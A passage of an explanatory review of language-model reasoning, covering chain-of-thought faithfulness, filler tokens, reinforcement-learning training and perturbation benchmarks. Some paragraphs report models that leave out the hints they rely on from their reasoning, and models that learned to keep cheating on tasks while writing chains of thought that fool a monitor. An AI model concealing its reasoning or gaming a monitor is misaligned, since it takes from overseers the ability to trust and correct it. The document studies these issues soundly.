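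The estimates were significantly more accurate when the model first generated values for intermediate variables, whether the researchers or the model chose the variables. Irrelevant intermediate variables didn't help. Steps also made little difference when every training example included nearly all the variables. When the examples grouped variables that had little influence on each other, the model never reliably learned the links it needed to chain together. Direct answers about unseen pairs tended toward the overall frequency of the target, like the 20% in the road example.

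A model trained on all the pairs together and answering directly also needed more than three times as much training to do as well as a model trained on clusters and reasoning in steps.

Unlike the theorems about depth, this explanation covers short problems, even those that combine only two facts, as long as the facts never appeared together in training. It explains the cup game less well, because a network could see millions of complete lists of swaps, each with its final answer, and still have too few layers to answer a long one directly. The artificial worlds are also very simple, and nobody has measured how much of the benefit in large models comes from facts that were missing such pairings in training.

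### Replacing the steps with dots

Extra passes alone do not seem to explain why written steps help, since meaningless tokens also add passes but did not improve answers in two studies. In 2022, Wei and colleagues prompted models to write a row of dots before the answer, and the models did no better than when they answered at once. Lanham and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), replaced the chains of thought of commercial models with periods and also found no benefit.

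The theory gives a reason to expect this for serial problems. When a model writes "4" for the ball's position, the next pass starts from that result. A dot carries no result, so adding dots lets the model do more calculations in parallel but no more in sequence. A transformer with a polynomial number of dots can still only solve problems in TC⁰.

Dots could still help with problems that split into many independent parts, such as the one in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024). The network gets a list of two-digit entries and has to decide whether any three add up to zero in both digits, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 05, 75, 22 and 13, the last three do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. The network can add one pair of entries at each dot's position, all in the same layer, and then check in the next layer whether a third entry brings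 any of those sums to zero.

A four-layer transformer solved lists of 12 entries with 100% accuracy when it had dots before its answer. Without dots it scored 66%, which the researchers describe as close to random, even though they trained it for five times as long. But it learned to use the dots only when its training also included written solutions that listed the sums of pairs. When trained on dots alone, it scored about 71% on lists of 14, no better than when it answered immediately. Written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results didn't help it use dots either. The network was therefore capable of using dots, but ordinary training didn't teach it to.

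Pfau and colleagues concluded that language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from dots, but that later ones might. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) found in *Reading Between the Dots* that some now do, without special training. They tested large open models, including DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, by putting dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between the question and the answer. DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% on questions such as adding 93 to the age at which Mozart died. On short chains of equations, it rose from 31% to 61%, and Kimi's rose from 18% to 36%. The gain was much smaller when DeepSeek had to recall two facts and add them (21% to 24%), and Qwen 3 480B, another large model, barely benefited. Filler placed before the question had no effect.

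Brauer and colleagues also examined the networks' internal states, using a method that converts the state at a middle layer into the tokens it would favor if it were the final layer. When DeepSeek added two facts, the first fact appeared at the early filler positions, the second at later ones, and their sum just before the answer. In wrong answers, the two facts usually still appeared but the sum was missing. They then copied the internal state at the filler positions from one problem into another. On questions with one fact, this typically moved the first problem's answer from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and in 13% of cases the model gave that answer. The model therefore used information held at the filler positions.

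On the equations, this hidden work looked like the model's usual single pass spread over more positions. When the model wrote explicit steps, each intermediate value instead appeared in its internal state immediately before the model wrote it. This fits the theory and is some evidence that the written values corresponded to the values the network was computing on this simple task, where the prompts fixed the format of the steps.

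### When the text leaves something out

Faithfulness is how far the chain of thought reflects what determined the answer. A row of dots is the extreme case of low faithfulness, since it reveals nothing about the computation. A more common worry is a chain of thought that reads well but omits or misstates the real reason for the answer. Researchers usually test for this by adding something to the prompt that influences the answer and checking whether it appears in the chain of thought.

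In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues inserted biasing features into the worked examples in a prompt, and the models wrote plausible chains of thought that didn't mention those features, according to Brauer and colleagues. Arcuschin and colleagues later found that models also made up justifications after the fact when answering realistic comparison questions with no planted bias.

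Reasoning models have the same problem. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) put hints into prompts and found that the models often relied on a hint without mentioning it. According to Brauer and colleagues, the models disclosed the hint less than 20% of the time in many settings, but much more often in some others.

These experiments show that a chain of thought can be seriously incomplete, but the model might still use the written steps along with the hint. A hint also makes an answer easier to reach, so the written reasoning is less necessary than it would be on a long calculation.

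### Putting errors into the steps

Changing the written steps is another way to find out whether a model uses them. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the first few steps of a solution to a GSM8K problem and asked them to finish it. The steps were all correct in one version, while another version included a calculation with the wrong result. The researchers used 100 problems for each type of change, and the table shows accuracy for some of the models.

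| Model | Correct steps | One wrong calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 98% |

The two smallest models lost more than 50 points. GPT-5.2 lost 7 points, a difference of only seven problems, which Aravindan and Kejriwal don't mark as statistically significant.

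In one problem, the partial solution contained the error 42 + 14 = 54. GPT-4o-mini continued from 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another, the partial solution contained the error 40 − 7 = 89. Gemini 3 Flash called this a typo, recalculated, and got the right answer. On the same problem, Mistral Large began by proposing to review the solution for mistakes, then used the correct value without identifying the error.

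Leaving steps out lowered scores less. Ministral 3B lost 15 points when it had to answer after only part of the working, while most of the large models lost nothing. At least one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote out the missing steps.

When the small models carry an error from the written steps through to their answers, this is evidence that the text affects those answers and that the models don't check what they read. The large models' success is harder to interpret. A model may correct the error in writing, as Gemini did, in which case its text still reflects how it got the answer. Or it may ignore the supplied steps and solve the problem again from the question, which is easy with grade-school mathematics. Either can produce a high score, so one has to read the response to tell which happened, and Mistral Large's response shows that even this may not be enough.

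The errors were also in text that the model had not written. A model might respond differently to its own steps, so the experiment can't show how often a model detects its own mistakes or how strongly its answers depend on reasoning it wrote.

### What one can infer from a chain of thought

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares a chain of thought to thinking out loud, and suggests that at best it could serve as a log of the system's thoughts. It could do so only for systems that actually use the chain to reason, so a useful first check is whether the model can solve the problem without writing anything. If it can't, the writing helps in some way, but if it can, the steps may be a justification added to an answer it would have given anyway.

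Replacing the written steps with filler tokens, such as dots, helps identify why the steps raise accuracy. If dots raise accuracy as much as steps do, the extra positions may be enough, and the words may matter little. If only the steps help, then their content matters, and the early results on word problems fit this pattern. A more direct test of whether the model uses a particular step is to change that step and see whether the answer changes accordingly, as it should if someone alters one of the ball's positions.

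None of this shows that the chain is complete. Suppose that there is a 50% chance that a model used a hint, and that models mention the hints they use 20% of the time. If the chain of thought doesn't mention the hint, the chance that the model used it falls only to:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 44%

If models mentioned such hints 90% of the time, it would fall to 9%. An explicit mention is much better evidence, since a model is unlikely to report a hint that it didn't use.

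An incomplete chain of thought can still be useful for monitoring. Emmons and colleagues, whose argument Brauer and colleagues summarize, say that a model struggles to hide its reasoning from a monitor on tasks it can't do without written steps, unless it has considerable help. This makes written reasoning most informative on long, serial problems and least informative where a model could have answered immediately. Training can make the reasoning less informative in either case. Baker and colleagues found that when developers strongly optimize a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning, the model can learn to keep cheating on its task while writing chains of thought that the monitor accepts.

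## How are models trained to reason, and does training add new ability?

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes a model much more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether it also gives the model new abilities or only helps it find solutions that the base model would have reached within a few hundred attempts. In experiments on small open models, most of the gain has come from making the model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, though there are exceptions on some kinds of puzzle.

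### From STaR to DeepSeek-R1

In 2022, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues introduced STaR, an early method for training a model on its own reasoning. The model writes a solution to each problem in a training set, and a program keeps the solutions whose final answers are right. The researchers train the model on those solutions and repeat the process. If the model fails on a problem, they show it the correct answer, ask for a solution that leads there, and train on that solution as though the model had found it unaided. STaR discards wrong solutions and keeps any solution with the right answer, even if its reasoning contains a mistake.

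In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tried to catch such mistakes. People marked individual steps in many model-written solutions as right or wrong, and the researchers trained a second model to predict these marks. They then used the second model to pick the best of many solutions to a problem. It picked a correct solution more often than a model trained only on whether the final answers were right. The drawback is that people have to read and mark a very large number of steps.

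*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's o1 (2024) as among the first large-scale uses of reinforcement learning for reasoning. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose with more training and more time to think, but it published few details of the training.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained a model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. It rewarded correct final answers and following a set format, but not individual steps. The main test was the 2024 AIME, an American math competition for strong high-school students. R1-Zero's average accuracy with a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training.

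The written reasoning changed too. Solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model started going back over its steps and trying other approaches. DeepSeek called one example of this an "aha moment". *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists slow training, badly structured text and the mixing of languages as problems. For the final model, R1, DeepSeek therefore trained the base model on some long worked solutions before starting reinforcement learning.

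### One round of training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs an automatic way to check a model's output, such as comparing a final answer with the known one or running a program against tests. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the availability of such checks as one reason the method became central to reasoning models.

Here is a problem from the 2024 AIME. A town has 900 residents. Of these, 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs, 562 own a garden spade, and all 900 own a bag of candy hearts. If 437 residents own exactly two of these things and 234 own exactly three, how many own all four? The residents own 2,024 things, which is 1,124 more than if each owned only one. The people with two things have 437 of these extras and the people with three have 468, which leaves 219. Everyone who owns all four has three extras, so the answer is 73.

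Suppose that a similar problem is in the training set. The model writes a group of eight solutions. A program gives each one a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. It then scores each solution relative to the group:

score = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one solution out of eight is correct, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331. The correct solution scores 0.875 / 0.331 = +2.65, and each wrong one scores −0.125 / 0.331 = −0.38. The scores depend on how often the model solves the problem.

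| Correct solutions | Score of each correct one | Score of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A rare success or failure therefore has a large effect. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the group.

Finally, training adjusts the model's parameters so that tokens in the correct solution become more likely and tokens in the wrong ones less likely. Let *r* be a token's new probability divided by its old one, and let *A* be the score of the solution it belongs to. A common version of the method adjusts the parameters to raise the average of:

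min(*r* × *A*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*)

The clip function keeps *r* between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a correct solution by more than 20% brings no further benefit, so one lucky solution can't change the model too much. The model then writes new solutions to other problems, and the process repeats for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

This way of scoring comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the standard algorithm for this kind of training. It is simple because it compares solutions with each other instead of using a second model to estimate how well the first should have done.

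Every token in a solution gets the same score, whether or not it helped. Yue and colleagues present a solution to the problem about the 900 residents as an example of correct reasoning by Qwen2.5-7B, a base model made by Alibaba. The model set up the right equation, but it added up the residents' possessions to 1,924 instead of 2,024, and the extra things to 805 instead of 905. Because both totals were 100 too low, the mistakes canceled out and the model still got the right answer, 73. An automatic check of the answer would reward the whole solution, including the bad arithmetic. Training will still tend to discourage careless arithmetic, because it should fail more often than it succeeds over many problems.

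The same solution shows why it is hard to say what caused R1-Zero's "aha moment". Qwen2.5-7B had not been trained with reinforcement learning, yet it twice rejected results that made no sense and started again before reaching its final equation. Several other studies that Yue and colleagues cite also found this kind of reflection in base models.

### Thinking longer and trying more often

A trained model can use more inference compute in sequence, by writing a longer chain of thought, or in parallel, by making several attempts. OpenAI's results for o1 showed accuracy rising roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each doubling added about the same number of points. If going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens adds 5 points, then going from 2,000 to 4,000 adds about 5 more, as does going from 4,000 to 8,000.

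*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made a Qwen base model's answers longer and more accurate. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained another base model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning and tested both versions on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. The average solution grew from 3,248 tokens before training to 6,504 after, and accuracy rose from 10.0% to 19.3%.

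Extra length doesn't help by itself. The trained model wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per solution, usually before checking something, while the base model wrote it 0.3 times. When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write "Wait" whenever it was among the five most likely next tokens, accuracy fell to 6.25%. All 282 solutions with six or more of these insertions were wrong, though some would have been wrong anyway, since most of the base model's solutions were. Writing "Wait" is useful when there is something to check, but in the middle of sound reasoning it can lead to mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also cite a study in which suppressing such words shortened solutions without reducing accuracy.

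Parallel attempts have a different limit, because someone or something has to choose among them. The next table gives averages over the four years of AIME problems.

| Model | One attempt | Majority vote of 16 | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B base | 10.0% | 16.7% | 30.0% |
| With reinforcement learning | 19.3% | 25.8% | 40.0% |

Voting captured less than a third of the possible gain for the trained model. Getting the rest requires a reliable way to recognize a correct answer, such as tests for a computer program. Even then, each further gain takes more attempts. In a larger experiment, the share of problems that the trained model solved at least once was 20% with 1 attempt, 30% with 4, 39% with 16, 52% with 64 and 61% with 256. Each fourfold increase in attempts added 9 to 13 percentage points.

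### How pass@k curves can cross

Researchers call this measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, then for a single problem:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems. This average can rank two models differently depending on *k*. Suppose one model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the others. Its pass@k is 60% for any number of attempts. A second model solves every problem 5% of the time, so its pass@k is 5% with one attempt. It overtakes the first model at 18 attempts and reaches 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99%, at 100 attempts.

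The first model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the second can solve problems that the first can't. The dispute over reinforcement learning is largely about whether it turns the second kind of model into the first.

In practice, researchers don't know *p*. They draw *n* solutions, count the number *c* that are correct, and calculate the chance that a random selection of *k* would include at least one of those:

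pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With one correct solution among eight, pass@4 is 1 − 35/70 = 50%.

### Evidence that training brings out existing ability

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models generally caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

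The gap could widen as training went on. The following results are for Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems that the researchers kept out of training.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training made the model almost three times as accurate on a single attempt, but it solved fewer problems within 256 attempts. Another trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once, while its base model solved those 19 and 4 more. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training methods don't extend a model's reasoning beyond what its base model can already do.

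Their own results include some exceptions. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, all six training algorithms they tried left the model ahead of its base model at 256 attempts, by about a point or less.

Lucky guesses are a bigger concern. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses, the number of attempts Yue and colleagues allowed on these problems, would include the right one about 64% of the time. Models don't guess uniformly, but base models give more varied answers than trained ones, so they are more likely to hit the right number by accident. Yue and colleagues removed 12 of the 30 problems as easy to guess, and the curves still looked similar. They also read the solutions to the hardest remaining problems and found valid reasoning for 5 of the 6 that they could judge, though judging this is difficult, as the solution with the canceling errors shows. Their best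 evidence is probably that base models also caught up in programming, where a guess will almost never pass a full set of tests.

Distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's solutions, had a different effect. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 stayed well ahead of its base model however many attempts each model got. The stronger model apparently supplied ways of reasoning that the base model lacked.

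Experiments with useless rewards also suggest that much of the improvement comes from abilities the model already had. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards and, separately, with rewards for wrong answers. Its scores on a mathematics benchmark rose substantially in both cases. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they can't have taught the model any. The researchers think training strengthened existing behaviors that tended to accompany correct answers, such as writing Python code while reasoning. Similar rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, which lacked the same useful behaviors. Correct rewards worked on a wider range of models, so these results don't show that the reward is irrelevant. But an improvement in Qwen models alone is weak evidence that a training method teaches reasoning, and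 much of the research in this area uses Qwen models.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) attributes most of the benefit of short training to formatting, with a modest real gain in reasoning if training continues. The researchers took 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. However, it already succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts, so it nearly knew how to do these problems, and the result gives little evidence about whether training helps with problems far beyond the base model.

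### Borrowing one token in 25

Zhang and colleagues measured how much a model has to change to get most of the benefit of reinforcement learning. Their program ran the base model and the trained model side by side. If both ranked the same next token as most likely, the program sampled from the base model. If they differed, it inserted the trained model's top token. It did this for about 4% of tokens, or roughly 250 per solution. Accuracy on the AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, which was 90% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

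The trained model nearly always started with "Alright", and making the base model start the same way raised its accuracy to 13.2%, a surprising share of the improvement for one word. Later word choices contributed more. In a sample of successful solutions, three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, while words that suggest a pause for reflection, such as "Wait" and "Alright", made up about 2%.

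Reinforcement learning could add a lot even if it changes only a few tokens, just as one good move in 25 could win a weak chess player many games. The hard part is choosing the right token. When Zhang and colleagues used the base model's top-ranked token at the same positions, accuracy was only 14.7%. Each inserted token also changed what the base model wrote next, and solutions became almost twice as long.

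A further test counts against the idea that training only makes the base model's likely solutions even more likely. Power sampling does this without training, by choosing whole solutions in proportion to their probability raised to some power. With a power of 4, a solution that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Power sampling recovered 18% of the gain from training on the MATH-500 benchmark and gave no consistent improvement on AIME. Training must therefore have favored some solutions for reasons other than how likely they already were, as one would expect if the rewards worked as intended.

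With 256 attempts, the base model and the trained model each solved about 61% of the AIME problems, while the combination of the two solved 67.5%. The combination's lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model fell just short of significance. The result shows that the trained model's score with many attempts understates the value of what it learned, because some of its choices helped more when combined with the base model's greater variety. Zhang and colleagues say it doesn't show that training created reasoning the base model couldn't produce.

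### Does longer training go further?

In 2025, NVIDIA researchers argued in a paper on a method called ProRL that longer training can expand what a model can solve. They thought that base models catch up mainly in subjects such as mathematics, where they have already had a lot of training, and that other kinds of task leave more room for new abilities. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles, and took measures to keep its answers varied. Their starting model wasn't a true base model, since DeepSeek had already distilled R1 into it.

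In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested the ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Four of the paper's eight authors had also worked on ProRL, so the paper is unlikely to be biased against it. These are the results for the second version of the model.

| Which model solved the question at least once? | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both | 2,388 |
| Only the ProRL model | 48 |
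| Only the starting model | 175 |
| Neither | 793 |

Chance alone would produce some gains and losses. If two identical models each had a 63% chance of solving a question at least once, 23% of such questions would appear as gains and 23% as losses. Chance would make the two about equal, but here losses outnumbered gains by more than three to one.

ProRL made the model much more reliable. On a difficult task of coloring the points of a graph, the trained model solved 96% of questions with one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, and both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task of counting animals' legs, the trained model solved 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it solved only 30%, compared with 40%.

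The best evidence for new ability comes from three tasks on which ProRL's first version stayed ahead at every number of attempts tried. One involves simplified, one-dimensional ARC puzzles, and another involves coloring graphs with 20 points. These results fit the NVIDIA researchers' claim that there is more to gain outside mathematics. The second version solved only 9 new mathematics questions and lost 62, but it also lost more questions than it gained outside mathematics, with 39 gained and 113 lost.

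ProRL's progress also slowed after about 3,000 steps. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, attributed this to too few attempts per problem and resumed training with 512 instead of 16. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of including a correct solution, while a group of 512 has a 40% chance.

| Training | Mathematics | Code | Logic puzzles and similar |
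|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL after 3,000 steps | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 134 more hours with 16 attempts | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 174 more hours with 512 attempts | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

The larger groups had already done better by 98 hours, so the extra time doesn't explain the difference. Liu and colleagues concluded that the plateau came from the training method and wasn't a basic limit of reinforcement learning. But the gains are small and are in single-attempt accuracy, so they don't show whether the model could solve anything new.

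### When does a sharper skill become a new one?

Strictly speaking, reinforcement learning can't give a language model a solution it had no chance of producing before. As Wu and colleagues point out, the formula that turns scores into probabilities gives every token a nonzero probability, so a base model could in principle write any text. The practical question is whether training can make common a solution that was once too rare for anyone to see.

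*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can add new ability by improving the simple skills that make up a complex solution. If a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right 60% of the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will succeed 36% of the time. In practice, the model has gained the ability to solve the problem without learning any new individual skill.

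This account makes the two sides look less opposed. Making existing skills more reliable can let a model solve new problems, as long as those problems combine the skills and the mistakes occur in individual steps. It wouldn't help with a problem that requires an idea the model almost never produces.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that in standard training, a model learns nothing from the problems that most require new ways of reasoning, because it never solves them and so never receives a reward. The paper argues that ordering the training problems into a curriculum can overcome this obstacle. It counts an ability as new if the trained model can solve problems that the base model couldn't solve in the same large number of attempts. That standard is reasonable, although a base model that fails a problem in 256 attempts might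 solve it in 10,000.

A controlled experiment in *Select and Improve* (2026) suggests which parts of reasoning can and can't improve through training. The researchers used small-scale arithmetic problems, some easier to solve forward from the starting values and others easier to solve backward. They first trained one model on forward solutions, one on backward solutions and one on a mixture, and then applied reinforcement learning to each.

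The models that knew one strategy improved on longer problems of the type it suited. They had learned from problems with 2 to 5 steps, and reinforcement learning extended much of that ability to problems with 6 to 9. But they made essentially no progress on the other type, and neither invented the strategy it was missing. Their overall accuracy stopped at about 60% for the forward model and 50% for the backward one. The model trained on the mixture at first picked a strategy at random. Reinforcement learning taught it to pick the right one, and it did much better.

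So in this setting, reinforcement learning taught the model to choose well among the strategies it already had and apply them to harder problems, but new strategies had to come from worked examples. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' results on distillation and with a comparison by Wu and colleagues, who trained the same 7-billion-parameter base model on the same problems, using either worked solutions or reinforcement learning. On one mathematics benchmark, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 41% with one attempt per problem, and the model trained on worked solutions scored 36%. With 256 attempts, they scored 55% and 67% respectively, and the base model scored 63%.

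### How much further can training go?

If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely, a trained model's limit is what its base model can solve in many attempts. After 450 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B solved 28% of competition problems in one attempt, while the base model could solve 69% within 256 attempts, so perfect training of this kind would more than double the trained model's accuracy. After that, progress would require better base models or new worked solutions. Small models can get these solutions from larger ones, but developers of the strongest model would have to find them elsewhere.

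If reinforcement learning can build new abilities out of existing skills, the limit on what it can add isn't fixed in advance. Each improvement lets the model sometimes solve slightly harder problems, which can then provide rewards for the next stage. Developers would need a steady supply of suitably difficult problems, automatic checks for the answers, and a lot of computation. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts needs about 1,000 attempts for each success it learns from, and a problem it solves once in a million attempts takes a thousand times as many. The base model would still matter as the starting point. Wu and colleagues doubt, for instance, that such training could unlock advanced reasoning in GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

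In mathematics, results from the small open models favor the lower limit, since losses have usually outnumbered gains. Puzzles are a partial exception, and the experiments with step-by-step skills show how the limit might move. But these models have at most 32 billion parameters, and most were trained for only a few hundred to a few thousand steps. Outsiders can't run the same comparison on the leading companies' largest reasoning models, because it requires the base models, which most of these companies don't release.

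## Do models fail when the wording, names or numbers of a problem change?

Changing the names and numbers in school mathematics problems lowered many models' scores in 2024, though some of the reported drops were small enough to be due to chance. Such changes lower recent models' scores only slightly. But an irrelevant remark in a problem can still change their answers, and many openly available models fail completely when the text is scrambled, even if the prompt explains how to unscramble it. Researchers call these small, controlled changes perturbations, and nearly all those discussed here don't change how the problem is solved.

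A model can get a perturbed problem wrong for reasons other than faulty reasoning. If a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6, a model might misread "uses 20" as "buys 20". It might plan the right steps but make an arithmetic error, such as working out 23 − 20 as 4. It might read and calculate correctly but choose the wrong steps, which is a failure of reasoning. Or it might refuse to answer. All four lower a benchmark score by the same amount, so the score alone can't show which one happened.

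### Turning a problem into a template

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 problems from the GSM8K test set and replaced the names and numbers with variables. The cafeteria problem would become a template in which a *place* has *x* pieces of *fruit*, uses *y* and buys *z*. The template includes a condition (*y* can't be larger than *x*) and a formula for the answer, *x* − *y* + *z*. A program then fills in the variables. In one version, a bakery might have 42 lemons, use 17 and buy 9, which leaves 34.

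The researchers, most of them at Apple, generated 50 versions of each problem, or 5,000 in all. They reviewed ten versions of each problem by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly. They then tested 25 models, giving each eight examples worked out step by step. These are some of the results.

| Model | 100 original problems | 5,000 new versions |
|---|---|---|
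| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0% | 79.1% |
| Mathstral-7B | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% |

When Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names, scores stayed close to those on the original problems. Changing the numbers lowered scores more. The researchers suggested that some of the original problems had leaked into the training data. They also hypothesized that models can't reason logically and instead "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data".

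A further test added conditions that lengthen the calculation. For example, the per-minute price of a phone call might fall after 10 minutes and again after 25, with a discount on bills over $10. With two extra conditions, Phi-3-mini's score fell to 37.5%, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 94.0%.

### Is the drop larger than chance?

Whether a drop like Mathstral's 6 points is statistically significant depends on what one treats as uncertain. Mirzadeh and colleagues divided the new problems into 50 sets of 100, each containing one version of every original problem. Mathstral's scores on these sets averaged 74.0%, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so the standard error of the average is 3.5 / √50, or about 0.5 points. If the 80% on the original problems is treated as exact, the drop is about 12 standard errors, far more than statistical significance requires.

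Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected to this test in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025). They argued that the comparison involves two samples of problems, so the original score is uncertain too. The standard error of a score of 80% on 100 problems is:

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points

Under these assumptions, Mathstral's drop is only about 1.5 standard errors, and researchers usually look for about 2 before calling a difference significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant if one accepts the assumptions.

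The objection seems right if the aim is to learn about a model's reasoning in general, because Mathstral might easily have scored 76% or 84% on a different 100 problems. The original paper also gives as evidence that 21 of the 25 models did better on the original problems than on the typical set of new ones. That would be very unlikely by chance if each model had been given separate problems. But every model had the same 100 originals, so if these were slightly easier than the new versions, nearly all the models would have done better on them.

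A model that gets 79% of problems right should vary in score from set to set about as much as Gemma2-9B did, though Mirzadeh and colleagues also found it striking that its best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart. If the model had a 79% chance on every problem, its scores on sets of 100 would have a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the actual figure was 3. Any model that scores well below 100% is likely to vary in this way. The variation does show that the model's success on some problems depends on the names and numbers, since a model that had mastered a problem would solve every version.

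### Larger numbers

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the new versions were slightly harder in one respect, because they contained larger numbers than the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues had chosen ranges close to those in GSM8K in order to test reasoning and not arithmetic. The difference is modest. For any given size, the share of numbers below it differs between the two sets of problems by at most 12 percentage points.

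To measure the effect, Długosz and colleagues gave each problem a score for how many digits it contains:

γ = Σ log₁₀(*n*)

The sum includes every whole number written in digits in the problem. For a problem with 23, 20 and 6 apples, γ is 1.36 + 1.30 + 0.78 = 3.44. Multiplying all three numbers by ten adds 3 to γ, making it 6.44.

They then reran 20 of the open models and fitted a statistical model to each one's answers. In the fuller version, the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) depend on three things:

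log-odds = ease of the template + *b* × (1 if the version is new, 0 if original) + *c* × γ

Each template has its own level of difficulty, so the analysis compares each problem with its own variants. The value of *b* shows whether new versions are harder, and *c* shows whether large numbers make a problem harder.

Without controlling for large numbers, only 8 of the 20 models, including Mathstral, had a statistically significant change in accuracy. Chance alone would produce one on average, so the effect was probably real for some models. Comparing each problem with its own variants can reveal a change that the simpler test misses, because differences in difficulty between problems no longer count as noise. Controlling for large numbers made the change non-significant in half of the remaining cases.

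The effect also depended on the prompt. Długosz and colleagues tried four other formats for the worked examples, two in ordinary language and two in Python. For five of the eight models, including Mathstral, the effect was not significant with any of the four formats. It is hard to see why changing the format would have helped if these models had depended on memorized problems. But there may still have been a drop, since a loss of a few points is easy to miss with only 100 original problems.

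In *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), Nezhurina and colleagues tested models' reasoning with versions of a sibling puzzle that needs almost no arithmetic, such as "Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is 7, because Alice is also his sister. Most of the models usually got it wrong, often giving the number of Alice's sisters instead. The better ones succeeded far more often with some numbers than with others, even though the only calculation is adding one. Large numbers can't explain that difference, so here the models failed to work out or keep track of how the siblings were related. Because the puzzle became well known, a newer model's success on it would be weak evidence of reasoning.

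### Counting what breaks and what gets repaired

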